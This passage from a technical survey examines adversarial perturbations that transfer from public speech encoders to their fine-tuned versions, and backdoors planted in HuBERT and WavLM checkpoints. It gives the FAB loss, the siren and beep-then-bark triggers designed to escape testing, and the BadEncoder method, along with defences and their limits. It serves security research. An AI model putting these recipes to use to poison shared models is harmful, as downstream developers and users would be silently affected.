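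Liao and colleagues relied on listeners to evaluate the altered recordings because the vocoder regenerates the entire waveform, which makes SNR unsuitable for this attack. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals when they heard both. When volunteers transcribed the altered recordings, their WER was 5.5%, so the speech was still intelligible to people even though the recognisers got 40% or more of the words wrong.

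Running speech through a vocoder could itself confuse a recogniser. To check, Liao and colleagues repeated the process without the loss term that rewards transcription errors, and Whisper-small's WER was only 6.6%, compared with 4.8% on clean speech. They appear to have run this control only on Whisper-small. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 might tolerate vocoded speech less well, in which case some of their errors would come from the vocoder.

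Liao and colleagues also played altered versions of 100 sentences through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, against 7% for unaltered speech played the same way. They don't say which recogniser transcribed these recordings. If it was Whisper-small, the test shows that the alterations still cause errors after playback and re-recording, but not that they transfer to a different recogniser under those conditions.

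## Attacks made on a public model and used on its private fine-tuned versions

When a company fine-tunes a public recogniser and keeps the result private, an attacker can still download the original. The private model started from the original's weights, so the original matches it more closely than any separately trained surrogate does.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, measured how much access to the public model helps in attacking a private fine-tuned version. Their attacker can compute gradients on the public model, called the base model, and never queries the private one. The attack is untargeted, which is enough to hide a recording from a keyword search or a moderation filter.

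### From the base model to its fine-tuned versions

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four recognisers on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice. Two were versions of Whisper. The other two, wav2vec2-large XLSR and MMS-1B, are multilingual models that take the raw waveform and use CTC. For each test recording, the attack took 50 gradient steps to raise the base model's loss on the correct transcript. It kept every sample of the added sound within

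|δᵢ| ≤ √(P(x) ÷ 10^2.7)

where P(x) is the average power of the speech. This guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB, so the added sound has at most about 1/500 of the speech's power. Software rated the altered speech 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility and 3.0 out of 4.5 for quality, mainly because of a faint hiss in the pauses.

The table gives the WER of each fine-tuned model on clean speech and then under attack.

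| Fine-tuned model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large XLSR | 12.2% → 86.2% | 19.8% → 109.9% | 22.9% → 105.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 84.0% | 14.2% → 97.9% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% → 86.7% | 12.5% → 83.6% | 24.7% → 110.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 9.6% → 68.4% | 12.6% → 75.8% | 24.9% → 106.1% |

The average word error rate (WER) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Ordinary noise does far less damage. Babble (many people talking at once) at 15 dB has about 16 times the power of these perturbations, but raised the WER to only 22.6% for the Polish wav2vec2 model and 15.6% for the MMS model.

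Most errors from the wav2vec2 and MMS models are words broken into misspelled fragments, which a reader would notice. Whisper can instead produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit thanking viewers for watching.

Nafez and colleagues say the attack is nearly as strong as one computed on the private model itself. They don't report an attack computed directly on the ordinary fine-tuned models, so the difference in strength for those models is unknown.

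The wav2vec2 "base model" in this experiment must already have been a speech recogniser, because it had a word error rate of 18.8% on Polish before Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned it, and a pretrained encoder alone doesn't output text. The attacker therefore started with more than an encoder like the released HuBERT Base.

In 2022, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* made adversarial recordings with a label-free attack that used only the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base encoder. It then tested the same recordings on three fine-tuned speech recognisers.

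| Recogniser | Clean WER | Attack at 30 dB | Attack at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| Same encoder, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, pretrained separately | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |

Access to the public encoder was enough to do serious damage to the model fine-tuned from it, even though fine-tuning had changed the encoder. At 30 dB, the attack had almost no effect on the separately pretrained model.

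### Whether more fine-tuning removes the weakness

Fine-tuning on more data gave little protection against attacks made on the public model in tests by Nafez and colleagues. They fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec2-large XLSR on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, testing each model after 30 hours of training data and then at 100-hour intervals. Clean accuracy kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points over the whole run and was still about 82% at the end.

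They conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental. That claim goes further than the experiment, which covered one language and a single pass through the data, left out MMS, and didn't measure how far the weights had moved. A developer who replaces the top layers with random weights before fine-tuning, as Pasad and colleagues did, might get a different result. The experiment does show that a company can't assume its model is safe just because it used a lot of its own data.

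A fine-tuned model may be more vulnerable to attacks made on the public original if fine-tuning changed fewer of its weights. In experiments on image models, *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found that these attacks worked better on models fine-tuned by updating only a small share of the parameters than on fully fine-tuned ones. If speech encoders behave the same way, encoders whose weights are left frozen would be the easiest targets.

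### Why Whisper's descendants are vulnerable too

Whisper had no self-supervised pretraining, yet its fine-tuned versions failed about as badly as the others. This is consistent with the conclusion of Olivier and colleagues that transfer requires such pretraining in both models, because that conclusion concerns targeted attacks between separately trained networks. Here the attack was untargeted, and the fine-tuned versions inherit Whisper's weights.

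*Recent improvements* reports separate results for these conditions. Its untargeted attacks had an SNR of 25 dB. For targeted attacks, the percentages in the table measure how much the output differs from the attacker's sentence, so 0% would be a perfect attack. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two surrogate–target pairs.

| Surrogate and target | WER, untargeted | WER against the attacker's sentence |
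|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base | 80%, 84% | 48%, 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base and Large, pretrained separately | 46%, 37% | 91%, 63% |
| One encoder with two decoders, trained only on transcripts | 121% | 86% |
| Separate networks, trained only on transcripts | 14%, 34% | 96%, 108% |

An untargeted attack transferred between two models that shared an encoder, even without self-supervised pretraining. The targeted attack on the same pair mostly failed. This is only one pair, but the result agrees with both later experiments. Shared weights are enough to cause errors, but forcing the model to output a particular sentence seems to require self-supervised pretraining as well.

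Even separately trained networks are not safe from untargeted attacks. Four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining resisted the targeted attack by Olivier and colleagues but still had WERs of 63 to 91% on the same recordings. That attack used 10,000 optimisation steps and was much stronger than those in the table.

Targeted attacks also transfer better between self-supervised models that share pretrained weights. In the ablation by Olivier and colleagues, attacks between wav2vec 2.0 recognisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had character-level success rates of 43 to 81%. The rates were 25 to 47% between separately pretrained recognisers, all fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech. Nafez and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks, so it remains open whether an attacker could make a fine-tuned Whisper model output a chosen command.

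### A defence aimed at the base model's perturbations

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the software repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to transcribe the attacked recordings correctly. If L_t is the loss of the private target model and θ its weights, the standard version solves

min over θ of the average of [ max L_t(x + δ, y) ], where the size of δ stays within ε

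Nafez and colleagues argue that this defense is broader than necessary, because it is meant to protect the model against every small perturbation, while the attacker they consider can only find perturbations that work on the base model. They use three other components.

**Perturbations made on the base model.** With L_b as the base model's loss, the software finds

δ_base = the δ within the limit that maximises L_b(x + δ, y)

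and trains the target to minimise L_t(x + δ_base, y). Suppose the target's loss rises at a rate of 3 in the direction that hurts the base model most, and at a rate of 4 in a perpendicular direction. The steepest rate of increase is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Standard adversarial training tries to reduce the 5. Training on the base model's perturbations reduces the 3 and leaves the 4 alone, which is all that is needed if the attacker has only the base model.

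**Mixed gradients.** An attacker who fine-tunes a surrogate of their own may find the directions this training ignores. The software therefore also makes perturbations using both models. If g_b and g_t are the gradients of the base and target losses, step j follows

(1 − wⱼ) × g_b ÷ ‖g_b‖₁ + wⱼ × g_t ÷ ‖g_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a gradient's absolute values. Over the ten steps used in training, the target's weight wⱼ rises evenly from 0.05 to 0.5. The aim is to find perturbations that harm both models, since those are the likeliest to transfer.

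**Stable features.** Let h_b(x) be the base encoder's output for the clean recording and h_t(x + δ) the target encoder's output for the altered one, each with d numbers. A penalty keeps the two close:

(1/d) × ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

The hardening method of Mousavi and colleagues also limits how far the features move. It measures this movement against the frozen base model's features, so training can't meet the limit by giving every recording the same features.

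The full loss adds these terms to the ordinary one:

L_t(x, y) + 4 × L_t(x + δ, y) + 2.5 × (1/d) × ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

At each training step, the software picks one of the two kinds of perturbation at random. It allows perturbations at an SNR of 22 dB, which is about three times the perturbation power allowed in the test.

Averaged over the three languages, the clean and attacked WERs are:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial training | TransferBreaker |
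|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large XLSR | 18.3% / 100.4% | 24.0% / 41.4% | 22.4% / 31.4% |
| MMS-1B | 15.9% / 93.1% | 20.5% / 38.0% | 18.5% / 26.4% |
| Whisper-medium | 15.6% / 93.4% | 19.0% / 48.4% | 17.8% / 27.5% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 15.7% / 83.4% | 17.5% / 43.4% | 16.9% / 26.0% |
| All four | 16.4% / 92.6% | 20.3% / 42.8% | 18.9% / 27.8% |

TransferBreaker removes most of the damage but raises WER on clean speech by 2.5 points. The increase is largest for wav2vec2, at about 4 points. This loss of accuracy would affect every recording a company processes, attacked or not.

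The defence trains on perturbations much like those in the main test, so it might resist only that attack. Nafez and colleagues tried seven other attacks on the Polish and Portuguese models, including some designed to transfer well. None produced a WER more than 3.6 points above the main test's, so the protection isn't limited to one algorithm.

Training takes about 1.8 times as long as standard adversarial training and 12 to 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. For wav2vec2, one pass through 30 hours of speech took 1.8 hours on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 8 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. The finished model runs as fast as before.

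### When the attacker trains with the same defence

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can apply it to the public base model and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues simulated this with surrogates trained on audiobooks instead of the target's Common Voice recordings. The table shows the word error rate (WER) for wav2vec2, MMS and Whisper-medium, averaged over Polish and Portuguese.

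| Training method | Clean speech | Attack from the base model | Attack from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| With stable features | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| With mixed gradients | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three parts | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The defense works best without mixed gradients if the attacker has only the base model. But that version does badly against an attacker who uses a surrogate model, and adding mixed gradients lowers the word error rate (WER) in that case by about 12 points. The full method includes them as a compromise between the two threats.

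Against the surrogate attack, it is only 1.9 points better than standard adversarial training. Nafez and colleagues trained each model once because of the cost and give no error bars, so this small difference could be partly due to chance. The advantage of nearly 14 points against attacks from the base model is much harder to explain by chance.

The protection weakens as the attacker learns more about the target, as the results for the defended wav2vec2 models show:

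| What the attacker has | WER, Polish | WER, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| A surrogate with the same defence, trained on audiobooks | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| The same, trained on the target's own data | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| The target's weights | 54.5% | 61.0% |

Keeping the weights private still helps, since even attacks made on a surrogate trained on the same data produced a WER 8 to 9 points lower than attacks made on the weights themselves. But a company that publishes its base model and its defence should plan for a WER of roughly 40 to 50% on attacked recordings, rather than the headline figure of 27.8%.

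### Cleaning the input

Input purification leaves the recogniser unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before transcription. It usually uses a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean audio from noisy audio. The defence adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that purifying the input with a diffusion model protected audio classifiers better than adversarial training did, including against attackers who took the purifier into account. Transcription is harder to protect because the cleaned audio has to preserve the details of every word.

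Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a purifier that adds noise to a recording and then cleans it. They used 900 sentences and the older recogniser DeepSpeech. Without a defence, 71–94% of the targeted attacks produced the attacker's exact sentence, depending on its length. After two steps of purification, none did, but the correct transcript was not recovered either. Character accuracy was only 40–46% on the attacked recordings, and on clean speech it fell from 78–86% to 65–67%. The attacks were not designed with the purifier in mind, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

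The purifier can also detect attacks. Kühne and colleagues compared each recording's transcripts before and after cleaning, and flagged the recording if they differed a lot. This caught 94 to 98% of the attacked recordings but also flagged 19 to 24% of the clean ones. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, these rates would mean about 200 false alarms for each attack caught.

Nafez and colleagues compared purification directly with training-based defences, using Whisper-medium and attacks made on its base model. These results are for Portuguese; the defences ranked in the same order under attack for Polish.

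| Defence | Clean WER | Attacked WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary speech denoiser | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The purifier more than doubled the errors on clean speech and still protected less than either training method. Its main advantage is that a company can add it to a finished product without retraining the recogniser.

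### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to several copies of a recording, transcribes each copy and combines the transcripts. The noise reduces the effect of a small perturbation, because noisy copies of the clean and altered recordings are similar inputs to the recogniser.

For a classifier, the system can choose the most common answer across noisy copies of the input. This doesn't work for whole sentences. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they aligned the transcripts of 16 copies and voted word by word. They also fine-tuned the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech.

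With the louder of two noise settings, the clean WER rose from 9.7% to 12%. An untargeted attack at an SNR of 25 dB raised the undefended recogniser's WER to 100%, but the defended versions reached that level only at 10 to 15 dB. The defence lowered the SNR needed for the targeted attack from 27 dB to 8 dB, so the attacker had to add about 80 times as much power. These attackers had the model's weights and knew about the defence, which made this a harder test than the one for the diffusion purifier. The defence's drawback is that it must transcribe every recording 16 times. Olivier and Raj didn't test self-supervised encoders, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for TransferBreaker.

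Smoothing can also come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with random noise of standard deviation σ, the transcript stays within a chosen WER of some sentence with a probability of at least p, where p is above 50%. Then it stays within that WER more than half the time for any perturbation with

‖δ‖ < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 99%, the limit is about 2.33σ. This applies to the whole perturbation, while the smoothing noise in one second of audio has a total size of about √16,000 × σ ≈ 126σ. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations about 54 times smaller in amplitude than the noise. With smoothing noise at 10 dB, that is an SNR of about 45 dB, so the guarantee would not cover any of the attacks at 20 to 30 dB described here. Olivier and Raj add that computing it would take thousands of transcriptions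 per recording, which they consider impractical for large recognisers.

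## A backdoor planted in HuBERT and WavLM that survives fine-tuning

The attacks described so far alter the sound and leave the public encoder unchanged. An attacker can also alter the encoder and republish it, as in the scenario of Yun and colleagues. Their attack, FAB (Foundation Acoustic model Backdoor), trains a public checkpoint further so that an everyday sound such as a siren makes its features useless. They tested it on HuBERT Base and WavLM Base with nine downstream tasks.

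FAB harms only developers who choose the altered file, and an unofficial copy can attract very few downloads, as the re-upload of WavLM Large on Hugging Face did.

### The same idea in image encoders

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted what they describe as the first backdoor in a self-supervised encoder. They consider an attacker who spreads the backdoor through the same republished file, and also a dishonest provider who plants it before releasing an encoder, so every user gets it.

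The attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "truck" for any picture with a small white square in the corner. The developer will train the classifier later, so the attacker can't target it directly and instead uses a picture of a truck from the internet to represent that class. The attacker then trains the encoder further, so that the features of any image containing the square move towards those of the truck picture. Two other terms in the loss keep the features of the truck picture and of clean images close to their original values. A classifier that recognises the truck should then give the same answer for any image with the square.

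The attack worked on 95 to 99.7% of the test images, and accuracy on clean images mostly changed by less than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues also attacked encoders released by Google and OpenAI, with success rates of at least 98.9%. But the attack depends on the classifier recognising the stand-in. With two other truck pictures, which the classifier got wrong, the success rates were only 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three pictures together brought the rate back to 99.2%.

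So a targeted attacker has to guess which categories a future product will use. FAB avoids this problem because it is untargeted. Targeted backdoors are more practical in a larger pipeline whose task the attacker knows, such as the systems in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025).

### Two goals in one loss

Let x be a clean recording and s the trigger sound, placed at a random point in it. FAB trains the encoder to minimise

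L_benign(x) + κ × L_back(x + s)

L_benign is HuBERT's masked-prediction loss on clean speech. L_back falls as the vectors of one chosen layer approach a fixed vector v, which is the same for every recording. The constant κ sets the balance between the two terms.

With L_back alone, the network could minimize the loss by producing v for every input, and any developer would notice that the encoder was broken. L_benign prevents this, because v contains no information about which sound is hidden in a clean recording. To keep both losses low, the network has to respond differently when the trigger is present. The content of v hardly matters. When Yun and colleagues replaced it with randomly drawn vectors, the triggered WER stayed between 92 and 97%, as expected if the damage comes from the vectors being constant.

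Using masked prediction to preserve normal behaviour proved important. Yun and colleagues compared FAB with Predefined Output Representation, an attack adapted from text encoders that keeps each clean feature vector close to its original value. With the best settings found in a search, that attack gave a WER of 14.2% on clean speech and 59.4% on triggered speech, compared with 11.4% and 98.4% for FAB. They leave the reason open. Matching the old vectors restricts every number in them, whereas masked prediction may leave more room for the backdoor because it restricts only what the network needs to identify the hidden sounds.

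Computing L_benign requires a projection matrix and codebook, which developers often leave out of a checkpoint. Yun and colleagues used substitutes derived from the encoder's own features. An attacker with the original parts and the original training recordings did only slightly better, so withholding these parts offers little protection. The attacker also needs a fair amount of speech. The triggered WER was still 81.6% with half of the recordings used in the main experiment, but fell to 25.4% with a quarter.

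### Why an intermediate layer matters

Suppose the trigger makes every frame's vector at layer k equal to v. The attention step in the next layer mixes information from different frames by taking weighted averages, and an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights. The feed-forward step then treats every frame alike. So layer k + 1 also produces one constant vector, as does every layer above it. A downstream model that takes a weighted sum of all layers receives

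hₜ = Σ wₗ hₜˡ (over the layers below k) + a constant

Only the layers below k still carry information about the recording. An attack on the last layer of a base model would leave 12 of the 13 layer outputs informative, and an attack on a lower layer would leave fewer.

The results for HuBERT fit this. Each row shows performance on triggered recordings after an attack on a different part of the network.

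| Output forced to a fixed vector | Transcription, WER | Keyword accuracy | Speaker identification accuracy | Verification, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 14.3% | 94.4% | 80.4% | 6.0% |
| Intermediate layer used for FAB | 98.4% | 28.0% | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Last layer | 96.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% | 7.3% |

Attacking the last layer is enough to ruin transcription, because the transcription system uses only that layer's output. The other three systems can also use earlier layers, so they mostly keep working.

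The attack on the convolutional layers had no effect, probably because each of their vectors covers only 25 milliseconds. A frame that contains none of the siren looks the same whether or not the recording has a siren, so the network can't collapse that frame at this stage. In the Transformer, attention lets a siren in one part of the recording change the vectors everywhere else.

When Yun and colleagues attacked either of the two lowest Transformer layers, speaker identification accuracy on clean speech fell from 81.9% to about 33%, which would expose the backdoor. One would expect this task to suffer, because systems that recognise speakers tend to rely on the lower layers.

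The argument above doesn't explain the results for every layer. An attack on one of the neighbouring layers left the triggered WER at 14.0%, no higher than the siren causes in an encoder without the backdoor. The table gives one result per layer, so this may just be a training run that went badly.

### What the siren does to each task

The main experiment used a siren at an SNR of 10 dB, which is plainly audible. Yun and colleagues call their triggers inconspicuous in the sense that a siren in the background wouldn't arouse suspicion. A HuBERT without the backdoor still performs well when the siren is present. The speech translation row gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the German output overlaps with a reference translation.

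| Task and measure | Untouched HuBERT, siren | Backdoored HuBERT, clean | Backdoored HuBERT, siren | Backdoored WavLM, clean | Backdoored WavLM, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, WER | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% | 11.4% | 98.7% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% | 93.9% | 25.0% |
| Intent, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% | 96.9% | 4.7% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% | 70.2% | 3.1% |
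| Diarization, error rate | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| Speech translation, BLEU | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 0.9 |

In the remaining three tasks on HuBERT, the siren raised the phoneme error rate from 5.4% to 99.8%, lowered emotion recognition accuracy from 61.3% to 34.7%, and raised the equal error rate of speaker verification from 5.5% to 31.3%.

This is much better evidence of a shared flaw than the adversarial perturbations, because one sound, chosen before anyone had built the downstream systems, damaged all nine of them, while Wu and colleagues had to compute a new perturbation for every recording. The damaged systems still do better than guessing, which would give about 8% accuracy on the 12 keyword answers and an equal error rate of 50% in speaker verification. Some information therefore still gets through, presumably from the layers below the attacked one.

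The verification figure doesn't show whether a real product would reject the right person or accept a stranger. If a user enrolled in a quiet room and a siren sounds when they next speak, the encoder should represent the two recordings very differently, and the system would probably reject the user. If the siren sounded during both recordings, their representations could be unusually similar, and the system might accept a stranger. The attacker can't directly control the system's decision, but the attack could still cause false acceptances as well as false rejections.

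Only the WavLM experiment altered a file that developers download. Yun and colleagues pretrained their own HuBERT Base on the original recordings because they wanted the codebook for comparison. The attack has not been tested on HuBERT Large or WavLM Large, which have 24 layers, so the best place to attack could be different.

### Quieter and more selective triggers

The backdoor also works with a quieter siren than in the main test. When it was trained and triggered at 20 dB, where the siren has a tenth of the power it has at 10 dB, the WER was still 93.4%, compared with 12.3% for an untouched encoder. Speaker identification accuracy stayed near zero at 1.4%, but keyword accuracy recovered to 47.4%.

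The attacker does have to plan for the quiet case. A backdoor trained on the 10 dB siren gave a WER of only 53.7% when the siren played at 20 dB. (The published table labels its rows as the levels used in training. But the row with no trigger gives ordinary clean results for every model, so the rows must be the levels at test time.)

A backdoor that responds to an everyday sound could also go off by accident, and a product that fails whenever an ambulance passes would soon attract attention. To avoid this, Yun and colleagues trained a version of HuBERT to respond only to a beep followed by a bark:

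| Sound added | Untouched HuBERT, WER | Backdoored HuBERT, WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Beep | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Bark | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Bark, then beep | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Beep, then bark | 14.2% | 81.9% |

The backdoor is somewhat weaker than with the siren, but it is not triggered by either sound alone or by the two in the wrong order, which makes it much harder to find by testing. A tester who played a hundred everyday sounds one at a time, including both of these, would see nothing wrong. The backdoored encoder even handles a bark alone slightly better than the original does, perhaps because its training included recordings with barking.

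### Through a loudspeaker

In most of these tests, Yun and colleagues added the siren to a digital file. To test transcription, they also played 204 recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop's microphone a metre away. In the test closest to a real attack, one loudspeaker played the speech while another, on the opposite side of the microphone, played a one-second siren.

| Condition | Untouched HuBERT, WER | Backdoored HuBERT, WER |
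|---|---|---|
| Digital speech | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Digital speech with siren | 13.8% | 99.9% |
| Speech played in the room | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Speech and siren from one loudspeaker | 25.1% | 80.7% |
| Speech and siren from two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

The backdoor still works with echoes and a cheap microphone, conditions that few of the adversarial examples in earlier sections were tested under. The siren started at a random point, so the attacker also doesn't need to time it to the speech.

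The room test weakens the claim that the trigger is harmless by itself, because the siren, which was about as loud as the speech, raised the untouched encoder's WER by some 10 points. The 83% WER in the last row is 58 points higher than the untouched encoder's, and only that difference can fairly be attributed to the backdoor. It is still enough to make a transcript worthless. The experiment tested only transcription, in one room and at one distance, so it provides little evidence about how speaker or keyword systems would perform.

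### Whether clean performance really stays the same

Yun and colleagues say that FAB preserves performance on clean inputs. On HuBERT, that is a fair description of eight of the nine tasks, but speaker identification gets worse with every trigger they tried.

| Encoder and its trigger | Speaker identification, clean | Speaker identification, triggered | Verification, equal error rate, triggered | WER, triggered |
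|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched (tested with siren) | 81.9% | 79.1% | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| Siren | 76.9% | 0.7% | 31.3% | 98.4% |
| Flute | 74.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 99.7% |
| Oboe | 72.9% | 1.9% | 16.0% | 98.5% |
| Bark | 70.2% | 7.3% | 15.6% | 96.0% |

With the siren, the system attributes 23.1% of clean recordings to the wrong speaker, up from 18.1%. With the bark, the error rate rises to 29.8%.

The loss is easy to miss because of how the paper presents its main results. It rescales each task so that the untouched encoder on clean speech scores 1 and plain filterbank features score 0:

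score = (result − filterbank result) ÷ (untouched result − filterbank result)

Filterbanks have near-zero accuracy at speaker identification, so the siren model scores about 76.9 ÷ 81.9 = 0.94 and the bark model 0.86. On a chart running from −1 to 1, a score of 0.94 looks like no change.

WavLM may lose even more accuracy. Its backdoored version identified 70.2% of speakers on clean recordings, while Chen and colleagues reported 84.5% for the released WavLM Base on the same benchmark. The two figures come from different laboratories, but differences in set-up probably don't explain the 14-point gap, because HuBERT without the backdoor scored 81.9% in this study and 81.4% when Yang and colleagues tested it.

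It isn't clear that the backdoor itself causes the loss of speaker information. Any encoder might lose some when trained further on a smaller set of recordings. Repeating the training with the clean loss alone would test this.

Either way, a developer who built a speaker identification system on the altered file and compared it with published scores would have a reason to be suspicious, while one who tested only transcription would get 11.4%, exactly as with the original. An attacker who knew about this could try to repair the weak spot, for example by adding a loss term for speaker information, so a normal score doesn't clear a file. (How to check a checkpoint before use is a larger subject, and a difficult one: a detector that Jia and colleagues adapted to image encoders was right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin.)

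### What "survives fine-tuning" covers

The evidence that the backdoor survives fine-tuning comes only from transcription, because Yun and colleagues followed the SUPERB recipes for the other eight tasks, and those recipes keep the encoder frozen. The results on those eight tasks do show that the backdoor still works after a head is trained on clean recordings, and they apply to the many products that use a frozen encoder.

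For transcription, the researchers followed the HuBERT developers' own fine-tuning procedure, which does update the Transformer. After 25,000 updates on ten hours of transcribed speech, the siren still produced a word error rate of 98.4%. The backdoor therefore survives real fine-tuning on a modest amount of data, but the result changes with more data.

### Removing it by further training

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the whole transcription system for 80,000 updates on up to 100 hours of speech, which took 12.8 times as much training as their usual procedure. With 80 hours or more, the word error rate on triggered speech fell below 20%, not far above the 14.4% for an untouched encoder.

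They call this fine-tuning "excessive", but 100 hours of transcripts is an ordinary amount for a company that is serious about speech recognition. The data2vec paper uses that amount as one of its standard comparisons, and Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours. Such a company might remove the backdoor without knowing it was there, but a small company that chose a pretrained encoder because it had only a few hours of labelled speech would keep it.

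By contrast, in the experiment by Nafez and colleagues, even that much fine-tuning gave little protection against adversarial perturbations crafted using the public model. A planted backdoor seems easier to remove by fine-tuning than the weaknesses an encoder develops on its own, perhaps because the network's performance depends on the features that adversarial examples exploit but not on the backdoor. The two experiments used different encoders and languages, so this is only a guess.

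An attacker who planted the backdoor with twice as many recordings could restore some of its effect when the developer fine-tuned on 60 hours or less, but not when the developer fine-tuned on more than that.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted a different kind of speech backdoor that responds to one person's voice, so nobody has to play a sound. They report that fine-tuning on clean speech removes this backdoor too. Disguising the speaker's voice makes the backdoor respond less often, but an attacker who prepares for the disguise can get around it.

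### Removing it by pruning

A developer with little labelled speech might try fine-pruning. Units that are nearly inactive on clean inputs may serve the backdoor, so this defence deletes them and then fine-tunes the rest of the model. The table shows how fine-pruning affected transcription by the backdoored HuBERT.

| Share pruned | Clean WER | WER with siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
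| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Pruning harms recognition of clean speech well before it weakens the backdoor much. At 60% pruning, the error rate on clean speech has doubled, and the siren still adds 14 points to the error rate.

Small keyword recognisers show the same trade-off. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried fine-pruning against targeted backdoors. In one network, it lowered the attack's average success rate from 92% to 25%, but accuracy on clean audio fell from 95% to 32%. In another, the attack still worked 80% of the time. They measured how deleting each unit changed the loss and found that some units contribute to both normal recognition and the backdoor, so deleting units would not fully remove the backdoor without harming recognition.

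Their alternative keeps all the units and changes the fine-tuning loss to

L + λ × ‖∇L‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Units that served the backdoor tended to have larger gradients on clean inputs, so the penalty should change them most. With 5% of the clean training data, this lowered the average success rate to about 10% in both networks and kept clean accuracy at 90% and 87%. It did less well on a third, where the attacks still succeeded 32% of the time. Zhou and colleagues worked with networks that recognise single words, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a backdoored HuBERT. It would be worth doing, since it needs far less data than 80 hours of transcripts.

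### Filtering the sound

Input filtering deletes some of the incoming frames to try to disrupt the trigger, without changing the encoder. It failed against FAB. Deleting 30% of the frames raised the clean WER from 11.4% to 39.7%, and the WER with the siren was still 99.1%. A siren lasts for many frames, and if attention spreads the effect of those that remain, the filter would have to remove nearly all of them.

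A filter that could recognise the trigger might do better. Krčo and colleagues mention earlier work in which voice activity detection, which keeps only the parts of a recording that contain speech, mitigated a backdoor in Whisper triggered by environmental sounds. This should help against a siren that sounds in a pause, but it would do little if the siren overlaps the words, which the attacker can easily arrange by playing it for longer.

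*SpeechGuard* (2026) goes further: it detects whether a recording contains a trigger and then tries to remove it. The method relies on speech and the trigger occupying mostly separate parts of the spectrogram. It seems well suited to a flute or a siren, whose energy is in a few narrow bands. A bark would probably be harder to separate from a voice because its energy is spread over many frequencies.

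Yun and colleagues tested their three defences only on transcription. No one has demonstrated a way to clean a backdoored encoder for speaker or emotion recognition, where developers usually freeze the encoder and have few labelled recordings. Since the original checkpoints are free, a developer who doubts a copy would do better to download the encoder again from its original source and retrain the head than to try to repair the copy.

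## Poisoned and perturbed encoders inside speech language models

A speech language model puts an encoder in front of a large language model. The encoder turns a recording into vectors, and a small network called the connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. The language model then produces a transcript, an emotion label or an answer to a question, depending on its instructions. All its information about the sound comes through the encoder, so a flaw there could affect every task. But developers usually train some of the parts after the encoder, and that training might remove the flaw's effects.

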